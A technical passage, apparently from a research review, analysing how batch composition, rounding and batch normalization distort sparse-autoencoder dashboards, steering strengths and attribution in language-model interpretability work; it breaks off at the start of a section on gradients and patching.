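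Another scheme, expert-choice routing, works much like BatchTopK, with each expert selecting its highest-scoring tokens from the batch. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reject this scheme for text generation because the selection depends on the whole batch, including later tokens. They instead give each expert a stored threshold.

These batch-aware methods are research proposals that their developers tested on open models. Some of the researchers behind Opportunistic Expert Activation work at Together AI, which runs open models for customers, but the paper doesn't report that the company uses the method. For an open model on standard software, routing is therefore unlikely to make one input's activations depend on other inputs, except through rounding. Developers of closed models rarely publish details about their routing.

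### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at every step, and the total is 100. If it adds in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, then rounds their sum of 100.8 to 101. The exact answer is 101.2. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

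Language models compute enormous numbers of such sums, using programs called kernels that divide the work among the many cores of a graphics processor. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains how the batch size affects the order of addition. Suppose a kernel must add the four numbers in each row of a table and has two cores. If there is only one row, the kernel splits it between them so that both have work, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. The sum of a row can therefore change slightly when other rows are present.

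The same thing happens in real code. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes an attention kernel that splits a sum into more or fewer pieces depending on the batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that serving software also switches between kernels according to quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch, so the results can vary even if each kernel always adds in the same order.

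*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the differences come from how the software groups a token's own sums, so the other inputs normally matter only through their number and lengths. An input's place in the batch matters in a few routines, such as some that add results across several processors.

Eight-bit number formats can also make an input's activations depend on the other inputs in its batch. To fit values into eight bits, some software divides them all by a common scale computed from the current batch. An unusually large value in one input then changes the rounding of every other input's values. Xin and colleagues note that a batch-invariant system needs either a fixed scale or a separate one for each token.

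### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and had the software always choose the most likely next token, which removes randomness from token selection. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

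Such differences also affect answers. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems through Qwen3-30B on SGLang, a common inference server, at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Average accuracy barely changed, so the effect would not be visible in an evaluation that reports only accuracy.

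For a dashboard, these counts overstate the problem. Once two completions differ in one token, the model's inputs differ too, and this widens the gap even if the batch has no further effect. A dashboard runs the model over fixed texts, so a changed token never feeds back into the input, and only the numerical differences remain. These are usually tiny but widespread. When Xin and colleagues recomputed the probabilities of tokens that a model had generated with standard software, only 1.0–47.7% of them matched to the last bit.

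### The price of batch-invariant kernels

A kernel that always adds in the same order can't adapt to the batch, and this makes it slower. In the test by Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the default software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Later projects reduced the cost:

- SGLang has a deterministic mode that builds on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an average slowdown of 34.35%. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode.
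- *LLM-42* uses the fast kernels to write a stretch of text, then checks it in a pass of fixed size and redoes whatever doesn't match. If one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues reached 911.
- *CoRun* processes each prompt alone and then fills up the batch with dummy tokens to a constant size while the model writes. One step of writing took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard software and 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels.
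- *Detent* fixes the choice of kernel before the server starts. The time per token was 1.04–1.17 times the normal figure, against 1.67–10.3 times for the servers' own deterministic modes.

The tests used different models and hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that the overhead has fallen a great deal since 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels built into the whole system and reports minimal overhead. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a setting for batch invariance that works on several types of processor.

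Interpretability researchers, however, need the activations to match as well as the text. *LLM-42* guarantees identical tokens, but the activations from its fast first pass still vary with the batch. Researchers using such a server would have to collect activations from the checking pass.

### When rounding switches a feature off

With ReLU, a rounding difference hardly matters because it changes a feature's activation by a similarly small amount. If the pre-activation moves from 0.001 to −0.001, for example, the activation falls from 0.001 to zero, which would noticeably affect only a count of active features.

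JumpReLU is different because its threshold $\theta$ is above zero. A pre-activation just above $\theta$ gives an activation of about $\theta$, while one just below gives zero. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. Suppose a feature's threshold is 2.01, and its pre-activation is 2.016 in one batch and 2.000 in another, the smallest difference the format allows in this range. The feature's activation is then 2.016 in the first batch and 0 in the second. TopK has no stored threshold, but it can have the same problem if two features are almost tied for the last place, because a rounding difference can turn one off and the other on.

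Gond and colleagues describe the same effect in text generation. Small numerical differences matter only when they change which candidate token ranks highest, and they usually don't. Choosing a token involves only one such decision, but an SAE with 16,384 features makes 16,384 on/off decisions per token, and some of these will be close.

How many features flip depends on how crowded the threshold is. Let $\delta$ be the difference in a pre-activation between two batches, and let $g$ again be the density of pre-activations, this time near the threshold. Then

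$$\text{expected flips per token} \approx g \cdot \mathbb{E}|\delta|$$

If $g$ is 20 and the average difference is 0.005, both of which are guesses, about one token in ten has a feature that flips. In the earlier estimate, BatchTopK with a batch of 16 tokens flipped about four features per token, 40 times as many. Over the 4.7 million tokens behind a Neuronpedia dashboard, rounding would cause roughly 29 flips for each of 16,384 features. For a feature that is active on 10,000 tokens, that is a change of about 0.3%, all of it among the feature's weakest activations.

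Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to rounding, because their router is also an on/off rule. If two experts are almost tied for the last place among those selected for a token, rounding can swap them, and the token's vector then changes by much more than its last digits. This can change even features far from their thresholds. The last expert selected has the smallest weight, which limits the change. In the test on mathematics problems, the text from Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, changed more often than the text from Llama-3.1-70B, which has no router, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to routing.

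## Effects on top examples and activation histograms

If each batch has its own cutoff or normalization, some inputs disappear from a feature's dashboard and others change rank. No one appears to have published a comparison of one SAE's dashboards under different batches, so any estimate of these effects has to be derived from the cutoff or normalization rule.

### Building a dashboard

The usual procedure has four steps:

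1. Cut a corpus into prompts of equal length.
2. Run the prompts through the model and the SAE, one batch at a time.
3. For each feature, keep the tokens with the largest activations, together with the text around them.
4. Sort the non-zero activations into bins for the histogram, and compute the activation density.

The basic example in *SAEDashboard* covers 256 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, processing 64 features at a time and 256 tokens per forward pass. A second example, which produces data for Neuronpedia, uses 1,000 prompts. Neuronpedia's published pages use much more text. Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens (3.1 million tokens) for a Gemma 2 9B feature that responds to the word "dashboard", and 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens (122 million tokens) for a Gemma 3 4B feature that responds to neural network architectures.

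Step 2 introduces batch coupling, and steps 3 and 4 then discard which tokens shared a batch. After that, a zero could mean that the feature's pre-activation was low or that the cutoff for that batch was high.

Both of these Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU. SAEDashboard accepts all BatchTopK SAEs from Decode Research's SAELens library, and these already come with a fixed threshold. So a BatchTopK dashboard goes wrong mainly when a researcher's own script leaves the SAE in training mode. In Stevens's implementation, every pass in training mode also updates the stored threshold, so a dashboard run on unusual text would shift the threshold that later runs use.

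### Strong features keep their top examples and weak ones lose some

BatchTopK can remove an example from a feature's list of top examples, but it can't change the order of those that remain, because it leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

Let $c_{\max}$ be the highest cutoff in any batch of the run. Any pre-activation above $c_{\max}$ keeps its exact value, whichever other inputs are in the batch. If a feature has pre-activations above $c_{\max}$ on at least $m$ inputs, its top $m$ examples are exactly the $m$ inputs with the largest pre-activations. For example, a feature that often reaches 8 in an SAE with cutoffs around 2 will have the same top examples however the researcher batches the inputs.

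A weak feature can lose even its top examples. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* points out that BatchTopK applies a single threshold to all features, so if a feature's activations are always small, even its strongest ones are close to the cutoff. Suppose a page shows 20 examples, and each of the feature's strongest inputs clears its batch's cutoff half the time. The page will then show 20 of roughly the top 40 inputs. About half of the true top 20 will be missing, and the strongest input has a 50% chance of appearing. If the researcher reshuffles the corpus and runs it again, only about 10 of the 20 examples will be the same.

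The examples that survive the cutoff are those processed alongside inputs with few large pre-activations. If those other inputs come from unrelated texts, this only adds noise. If they come from the same text, it favours some kinds of text over others. For example, a weak feature for expressions of doubt might have equally large pre-activations in forum posts and court opinions. Court opinions are denser, with more large pre-activations across all features, so their cutoffs are higher. The feature's top examples would then come mostly from forum posts.

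### Batch normalization can reorder any list

In an image model with batch normalization in training mode, the rest of the batch can change the ranking of top examples even for strong features. Suppose a unit has the value 10 on one photograph, in a batch with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. Its normalized value is 0.5. On another photograph the unit has the value 6, but that batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the normalized value is 2. The second photograph then ranks above the first, even though its value before normalization was lower.

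Similar inputs in the same batch also push each other down. Suppose that $q$ of the $n$ inputs in a batch have the same high value and the others are at zero. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, each of the high inputs gets

$$y = \sqrt{\frac{n - q}{q}}$$

Normalizing over the batch cancels out the high value itself, so a wolf detector's output on a photograph of a wolf depends on how many other images in the batch show wolves. In a batch of 32, the output is 5.6 if only that photograph shows a wolf, 3.9 if two do, 1.7 if eight do, and zero if all 32 do. Many image datasets are stored with one folder per class, so a script that reads them in order produces batches from a single class. The top examples for "wolf" could then be pictures from other classes that happen to have a wolf in the background.

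An SAE feature's activation usually depends on many units at once, so the effect on it is harder to predict, but even large activations can be affected.

### How the cutoff shapes the histogram

For BatchTopK, a short formula gives the effect on the histogram. Let $p_i(v)$ be the density of feature $i$'s pre-activations over the corpus. In *VFUSE*, which applies SAEs to models of protein structure, Yu and Olson (2026) write the cutoff as a function of all the pre-activations in the batch. The cutoff therefore varies across the batches of a dashboard run. Let $G(v)$ be the probability that it is at or below $v$.

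An input with pre-activation $v$ enters the histogram only if the cutoff of its batch is no higher than $v$. If the companions are roughly independent of the input, this happens with probability $G(v)$, so the recorded density is

$$r_i(v) = p_i(v)\,G(v) \quad \text{for } v > 0,$$

and all the other inputs count as zeros.

With a fixed threshold $\theta$, $G$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\theta$, and the histogram has a clean left edge there. With BatchTopK, $G$ rises gradually from 0 at the lowest cutoff to 1 at the highest, so the edge becomes a ramp, and only the part of the histogram above the ramp is exact. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* uses the average cutoff over a number of batches as the fixed threshold. If the dashboard's batches resemble those, the clean edge would lie at the ramp's centre.

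Take the cutoffs from the earlier example, where input A met a cutoff of 1.0 next to the quiet input B and 3.0 next to the busy input C. If both kinds of companion are equally likely, the average cutoff is 2.0:

| Pre-activation | Chance of being recorded, $G(v)$ | Value on the dashboard | Value with a fixed threshold of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.2 | 1/2 | 2.2 or 0 | 2.2 |
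| 1.2 | 1/2 | 1.2 or 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pre-activation of 2.2 is recorded in the histogram as 2.2 half the time and as zero otherwise. Each bar between 1.0 and 3.0 is therefore half as tall as it would be in a histogram of the pre-activations.

The independence assumption is never exactly true, because the input itself helps to set the cutoff. A single token has almost no influence in a batch of 4,096, but it does matter in a batch of ten. The assumption fails more seriously when the other tokens in the batch come from the same text. $G(v)$ must then be replaced by the probability that the cutoff is at or below $v$ given that this input's pre-activation is $v$. The cutoff is usually high for a feature specific to dense legal text, so its ramp lies further to the right than that of a feature for small talk. In a BatchTopK SAE, this difference would come from the other tokens in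 the batch, but someone comparing the two histograms might conclude that the legal feature has a higher threshold, as it could in a JumpReLU SAE.

### Firing frequency and dead features

The firing frequency, which dashboards report as activation density, is the total area of the recorded histogram. Let $S_i(t)$ be the share of inputs whose pre-activation is at least $t$. A fixed threshold gives a frequency of $S_i(\theta)$, while BatchTopK gives the average of $S_i(c)$ over the cutoffs. If the companions are independent of the input, $\theta$ is the average cutoff and the fluctuations are small, the difference is

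$$\rho_{\text{batch}} - \rho_{\text{fixed}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i'(\theta)\,\text{Var}(c)$$

Large pre-activations are usually rarer than small ones, so the slope $p_i'(\theta)$ is negative and the difference is positive. Quiet batches add more weak activations than busy batches remove, so the dashboard overstates how often the feature is active.

Suppose the density of the feature's pre-activations falls exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each distance $s$, and the cutoffs follow a normal distribution. The dashboard overstates the frequency by 13% if the cutoffs' standard deviation is half of $s$, and by 65% if it equals $s$. For a strong feature with hardly any inputs near the cutoff, there is almost no error.

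A larger corpus doesn't reduce this bias. The "dashboard" feature in Gemma 2 9B has a density of 0.003%, which is roughly 90 tokens if the figure comes from the same prompts. Sampling error would be around 10%, enough to obscure a bias of 13%. The feature in Gemma 3 4B has a density of 0.370%, or about 450,000 tokens, and a sampling error well below 1%. These two SAEs don't have the bias because they use JumpReLU. But a BatchTopK dashboard the size of the Gemma 3 4B one would still have the full 13% error, even though its density would look precise to three digits.

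Counts of dead features are more fragile. A feature is dead if it never becomes active over some stretch of data, so a single activation in a batch with a low cutoff is enough for it to count as alive. With cutoffs of 1.0 and 3.0, a feature that peaks at 1.2 on ten tokens in different batches has a 99.9% chance of being active at least once, yet with a fixed threshold of 2.0 it would always be off. A count taken during training can therefore miss features that are dead in the finished SAE. It can also make very rare features look dead when they aren't. A feature that reaches 2.2 on only three tokens has a one-in-eight chance of looking dead, although it would be active on all three with the fixed threshold.

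Yu and Olson report that all 12,288 features of their SAEs are alive. Such a count describes the features a user will see only if it used the stored threshold rather than the training batches.

Some training procedures act on the count. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, trains a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 features on a model that generates molecules. It treats a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout the preceding epoch, one full pass over the training data. From epoch 20 onwards, it resamples dead features every ten epochs, up to 2% of them at a time. A miscount could therefore erase a rare feature, not just misreport it. This is probably uncommon with batches of 512 molecules, because the feature would have to stay below the cutoff in every batch of the epoch.

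### Labels that fit the wrong examples

Errors in a feature's list of examples carry over to its label. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* labeling method gives a language model 24 tokens of text around each top activation. If the examples for the doubt feature all come from forum posts, the language model may reasonably label it "informal expressions of doubt", because it has no information about the court opinions that the cutoff removed.

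Checking the label against more data doesn't necessarily help. Oozeer and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which reads the label and predicts which texts activate the feature from a set with different activation strengths and some controls. The correct answers come from the recorded activations, so a court opinion that expresses doubt could end up among the controls. The judge would then be marked wrong on that text if it had the accurate label, "expressions of doubt", and right if it had the mistaken one. For a rare feature, randomly drawn controls would seldom include such a text, so the score would hardly change either way.

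A feature can also get a perfect score when its set of examples is strange. In experiments by Oozeer and colleagues, one BatchTopK feature had the label "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors" and a score of 1.0. They suspect that the feature combines unrelated concepts, though batch coupling may have nothing to do with this case.

### Why the page looks normal

Every example on a BatchTopK dashboard shows a pre-activation that the feature really had on that text. Missing examples leave no gap, because the next ones in the ranking take their places. The histogram also looks plausible. If a feature reaches 20 and the histogram has 50 bins, each bin is 0.4 wide, so a ramp 0.7 wide spans only two or three bins. For a weak feature, the ramp may cover most of the histogram, but it forms a smooth hump that could easily be the feature's real distribution.

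Batch normalization can make a dashboard look tidier. It gives a unit's activations the same mean and standard deviation in every batch, so the unit's pooled histogram is well centred whatever the original values were.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* describes automated tests that the average number of active features in a batch equals k. This is a sensible way to check that the code implements BatchTopK correctly, but it doesn't detect the effect of batch composition on activations, because the average equals k whether the inputs are nearly identical or well mixed.

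Batch coupling is much harder to see than other mistakes with the same SAE, because it keeps the overall number of active features right and changes which inputs they appear on. By contrast, if the stored threshold in Stevens's code is still zero in evaluation mode, every positive pre-activation survives, and the densities on the dashboard would be far too high. Something similar would happen if a tool computed only 64 features at a time and applied BatchTopK to that block alone. SAELens sets k to 100 by default, so k would exceed the number of features in the block and BatchTopK would not switch any of them off.

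### When large batches make the effect negligible

SAE researchers have good reason not to worry about these effects, because the cutoff barely changes between large, shuffled batches. The ramp then narrows almost to a step, and the errors in top-example lists, activation frequencies and feature labels become negligible.

Several papers rely on this reasoning. *Priors in Time* (2025), which analyses the assumptions different SAEs make about their data, treats the entire dataset as one batch for simplicity. BatchTopK then amounts to applying the same penalty on active features to every input. With several batches, each batch has its own penalty, but the paper treats this as only a change in constants. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* calls the fixed threshold it uses after training "equivalent" to BatchTopK.

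The available measurements are consistent with this, but they are averages. Yu and Olson trained an SAE with k = 80 and found an average of 79.9 active features per input on unseen data. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compares a fixed threshold with ordinary TopK on the same BatchTopK SAE, and the overall scores differed by only 0.0013. Both rules apply to each token separately, so the comparison doesn't measure the influence of other tokens in the batch, but it shows that an overall score can stay almost the same when the activation rule changes. The score could also stay almost the same while a weak feature loses half of its top examples.

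The argument also assumes that dashboard batches resemble training batches, which is often false. In the SAELens training example, each batch has 4,096 tokens drawn from a buffer of 1,024 prompts, each 256 tokens long. If the software shuffles the buffer, a token shares its batch with an average of about four other tokens from its own prompt. With SAEDashboard's batches of 256 tokens and prompts of 128 tokens, it would share its batch with 127.

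All of the figures are rough estimates of the difference, derived from the guesses used in the earlier estimates ($\sigma = 16$, $g = 20$ and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same text). The last column is for a pre-activation 0.1 above the average cutoff. The approximation is less reliable for the smallest batches.

| Batch | Typical change in active features per token | Standard deviation of the cutoff | Chance that the pre-activation becomes zero |
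|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens from a shuffled buffer of 1,024 prompts | 0.3 | 0.015 | practically none |
| 256 tokens from 256 unrelated texts | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 256 tokens from two unrelated texts | 3.7 | 0.19 | 29% |
| 256 tokens from one document | 5.1 | 0.26 | 35% |
| One prompt of 12 tokens | 6.7 | 0.33 | 38% |

In the first row, the objection holds even for weak features. In the other rows, it holds for strong features, whose examples lie far above the cutoff, but becomes steadily less true for weak ones.

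Shuffling whole prompts is not enough, because each prompt still enters the batch as a block of related tokens. Processing the corpus in document order is worse, because a book or a long program becomes many consecutive prompts that fill one batch after another. Larger batches then help only if they include many different documents.

Prompts that users type themselves are the most extreme case, since they are short and usually about one thing. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced an option to send up to four prompts in one request to an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, each with at most 256 tokens, so a request has at most 1,024 tokens. This small size is harmless if the SAE processes each token separately. If the service used the training rule instead, a prompt's activations would depend on the other prompts in the request.

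On such a service, a visitor could paste in one of a weak feature's top examples and get an activation of zero. They could also type a simple sentence, which has a lower cutoff than the corpus, and find the feature active at 1.2, a value that hardly appears in its histogram. Visitors can't currently make these comparisons for a set of BatchTopK features that Adam Karvonen released in May 2026, because Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page offers dashboards for them but no live inference.

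## Effects on steering strength

Top examples and histograms show when a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. Steering experiments test this by changing the feature and observing the output. A researcher who reports that a feature works "at five times its maximum" takes the maximum from recorded activations and usually compares the steered output with an unsteered one. Both the maximum and the unsteered output can depend on the other inputs in the batch.

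### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + s\,d_i$$

The strength $s$ is the same whether or not the feature is already active. Neuronpedia steers this way by default, according to its documentation page *Steering*. The page's example steers a Gemma 2 2B feature with a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, which adds 154 times the feature's vector.

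Clamping instead sets the feature to a chosen value $c$. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the model's vector into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. They replaced the feature's activation in the reconstruction with $c$, left the error unchanged, and passed the sum to the later layers. This adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the model's vector. If a feature is at 3, adding 10 takes it to 13, while clamping it to 10 adds only 7.

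The evidence on whether adding or clamping works better is mixed. The online article *the eiffel tower llama* reports that clamping brought the concept into the text more effectively than adding, without harming fluency. Results for Gemma models on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, favor adding.

### The recorded maximum as a unit

A steering value of 10 is extreme for a feature that never exceeds 2 in ordinary text but unremarkable for one that often reaches 20, so researchers often give strengths as multiples of the feature's largest recorded activation. Templeton and colleagues used the maximum over the SAE's training data as their unit. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. At three times its maximum, a feature for errors in code made the model invent an error message for correct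 code.

The researchers typically tried steering values from −10 to 10. Values of ±100 produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Interesting results usually required values outside the range seen in training data. The researchers suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with related features, and they changed only one feature.

Later work uses both relative and absolute strengths. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests one, two and five times each feature's maximum on a set of evaluation prompts, but adds these amounts instead of clamping to them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamped features of Gemma 2 9B to 20 absolute values between 100 and 575. They chose the best value for each feature, since they didn't expect all features to need the same one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*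 (2026) adds a direction of length one, multiplied by a fixed number such as −1,000. The vectors of the Qwen model it steers average 1,577 in length on the prompts.

### The same multiple, different doses

BatchTopK can lower a feature's recorded maximum but never raise it. Suppose a weak feature's two largest pre-activations in a corpus are 2.8 and 2.0, and the cutoff is either 1.0 or 3.0, depending on the other inputs in the batch. In one run, both examples land in batches with a cutoff of 1.0, so the recorded maximum is 2.8 and "five times the maximum" is a steering strength of 14. After a reshuffle, the top example lands in a batch with a cutoff of 3.0, and its activation becomes zero. The recorded maximum is now 2.0, so the same description means a strength of 10.

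So large a gap between the top two examples is unusual for a feature with many examples. Suppose that large pre-activations thin out exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each distance $s_0$, and that each clears its cutoff with probability $q$, independently of the others. The gap between the $j$-th and the next largest then averages $s_0/j$, and the recorded maximum drops past that gap only if the top $j$ examples all become zero. This gives

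$$\text{expected shortfall} = \sum_{j \ge 1} (1-q)^j\,\frac{s_0}{j} = s_0 \ln\frac{1}{q}$$

With $q = 1/2$ and $s_0 = 0.4$, the shortfall is 0.28, or 10% of a true maximum of 2.8. Under the same assumptions, a corpus ten times as large would raise the maximum by 0.92, so the choice of corpus affects the maximum more than the batches do. But corpus size is easy to report, and hardly anyone records which texts shared a batch.

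A 10% error in the unit often does no harm. Researchers who adjust the multiple until the output looks right compensate for the error without noticing, though they have little room for error if the useful range is as narrow as *The Eiffel Tower Llama* found. The error also matters when a researcher applies one multiple to many features. If the activations came from BatchTopK in training mode, the researcher would steer weak features less strongly than intended and strong ones at the intended strength, so the weak features would seem to have less influence on the model than they do.

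An error in a published steering strength carries over to later work that reuses it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) takes 16 features of Llama-3.1 8B, with coefficients between 0.342 and 1.120, from an earlier project called CorrSteer. It tests 1,024 combinations of these features with the coefficients held fixed. Nothing suggests that the coefficients are wrong, but a mistake in one would affect every combination that includes it.

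Batch normalization in training mode can cause much larger errors. In the earlier wolf-detector example, the output was 5.6 when one photograph in a batch of 32 showed a wolf and 1.7 when eight did. Five times the maximum would be 28 in the first case and 8.7 in the second.

An absolute strength doesn't solve this problem if the researcher steers before the normalization layer, because the layer rescales the added amount. If they add 4 to a unit's value on one input in a large batch, the normalized value rises by 2 when the batch's standard deviation is 2, but only by 1 when it is 4. If they add 4 on every input, the batch mean also rises by 4 and the layer subtracts it, so the steering has no effect on that unit.

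### Clamping before or after selection

A clamp can also change inputs that the researcher never meant to steer. This happens if the code changes pre-activations before BatchTopK selects which ones to keep. Take input A and its quiet companion B from the earlier example, with k = 2, so that BatchTopK keeps four numbers. Now clamp B's features 3 and 4 to 10:

| | Activations of A | Activations of B |
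|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Clamp before selection | 5.0, 2.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Clamp after selection | 5.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0 | 1.0, 0, 10, 10 |

In the middle row, the two clamped values take two of the four places. A's feature 3 switches off, although nobody steered A, and B loses the only feature that was active without clamping. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's vector, A's vector loses $1.2\,d_3$, and the model's output for A may change.

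Clamping one feature at every token takes at most one place per token. With k = 32, about one in 32 of the other active features switches off, always among the weakest. Using the earlier guess of 20 pre-activations per unit near the cutoff, the cutoff rises by about 0.05. Once the clamped value is above the cutoff, increasing it displaces no more features, since 1,000 takes no more places than 10. BatchTopK sets a clamped value below the cutoff to zero, so a sweep of increasing strengths would have no effect at first, and then all the displacement would appear at once.

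The published procedures avoid displacement by changing features after the activation rule has been applied. Jørgensen and Hansen's formula replaces the feature's value at that stage. *AbsTopK* (2025), which concerns SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, clamps the finished feature vector. SAELens' *Usage Guide* gives an example that changes activations at a point called "hook_sae_acts_post". Displacement is therefore mainly a risk in custom code that edits pre-activations. With a fixed threshold, even that code could not affect A, because whether one input is kept would not depend on the others.

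Clamping after selection still uses the current activation, which may be wrong. When A shares a batch with the busy input C, its feature 2 is recorded as zero, although its pre-activation is 2.2. Clamping the feature to 10 then adds 10 instead of 7.8. This discrepancy can't exceed the cutoff, so it hardly matters when clamping a strong feature to ten times its maximum. It matters more for clamps within a feature's normal range.

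### Steered and unsteered copies in one batch

Sweeps over steering strength require many runs. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 texts per feature, one for each of 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths. Neuronpedia's steering interface always returns a default output along with the steered one. The efficient way to produce such comparisons is to put steered and unsteered copies of the same prompt into one batch. In a coupled system, the steered copies can change the unsteered copies that serve as their baseline.

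Suppose that a researcher steers an early layer and uses a BatchTopK SAE at a later layer to find out which features respond. The unsteered prompt has A's pre-activations of 5.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.3. Steering raises them to 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. With k = 2, the results are:

| Method | Active without steering | Active with steering | Apparent effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies in one BatchTopK batch | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | Turns on 2 and 3 |
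| Each copy in its own BatchTopK batch | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | None |
| Fixed threshold of 2.0 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Turns on 3 and 4 |

Feature 2 was already active without steering, but in the shared batch the steered copy displaces it from the baseline, so it looks like a side effect of steering. Using separate batches prevents this but hides the real change, because BatchTopK keeps the same total number of activations however strong they are.

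Longer vectors take more places, and steering tends to lengthen the model's vectors, so steered copies will often take more places than unsteered ones. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a coefficient of −1,000 made the vectors 1.57 times as long while the model was writing.

This artefact is easy to mistake for a real side effect, because steering has many. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) explains one cause. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of $r$, adding $s$ times one direction also shifts the other feature by about $s \times r$. With a similarity of 0.3, adding 10 times one direction shifts the other feature by about 3. Side effects also appear in the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, which tests factors from −5 to 5, steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias but also lowered accuracy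 on the same bias test. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question and found that higher strengths made the questions fit their type better but reduced fluency.

Overlap between directions changes only the steered copy, and its effect grows with steering strength. A contaminated baseline means that the unsteered copy has changed. The shape of the curve as steering strength varies is not enough to distinguish the two, because *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* finds, in theory and in tests on eleven language models, that steering effects can reverse as strength increases.

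With batch normalization in training mode, a sweep can become meaningless. Suppose that a unit has the value 4 on an image, and that a batch contains four copies of the image, to which the researcher adds 0, 1, 2 and 5 before the normalization layer:

| Amount added | Training mode | Evaluation mode (stored mean 3, standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.53 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
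| 5 | 1.60 | 3.0 |

If a ReLU follows, the unit is off for the unsteered copy in training mode but on in evaluation mode. Increasing the added amounts tenfold, to 0, 10, 20 and 50, would give exactly the same four numbers in training mode, because the standard deviation that the layer divides by also grows tenfold. The curve looks like a normal response to increasing doses but contains no information about their absolute size.

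In a mixture-of-experts model with limited capacity, tokens from copies of one prompt tend to go to the same experts and fill them up. Whether the unsteered copy keeps an expert may then depend on its place in the batch.

The batch size can also change automatically during an experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen's code halves the batch whenever the GPU runs out of memory. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, so this causes only rounding differences. With BatchTopK in training mode, it would change which copies compete with one another.

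### When steering is safe

If the model itself is batch-invariant, adding a fixed vector at an absolute strength has an effect that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The formula $h(x) + s\,d_i$ contains neither the feature's current activation nor its recorded maximum. The direction $d_i$ is part of the SAE's stored weights, so it is the same even if the SAE is left in BatchTopK training mode. Under the same condition, clamping to an absolute value is also independent of the batch if the SAE uses JumpReLU or a fixed threshold.

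An absolute strength still needs a reference point. The length of the model's own activation vectors can provide one without any recorded feature activations. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the best strength is about half the typical length of a layer's activation vectors.

Rounding can still differ between runs on standard inference servers, such as the one behind Neuronpedia's steering. Neuronpedia lets users fix the random seed to reproduce an output, but the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the order in which the server adds numbers. At very low steering strengths, a few changed words could therefore come from rounding, as in the Feynman test by Thinking Machines, rather than from the feature.

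## Effects on attribution scores

Attribution divides credit for a model's output among parts of the input or among features. Most attribution scores have the activation as a factor, so an error in the activation carries over to the score. A coupled system can also produce wrong scores from correct activations, because a score measures how an output responds to a change, and a change to one input can alter the outputs for others in the batch.

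### Gradients, ablation and patching

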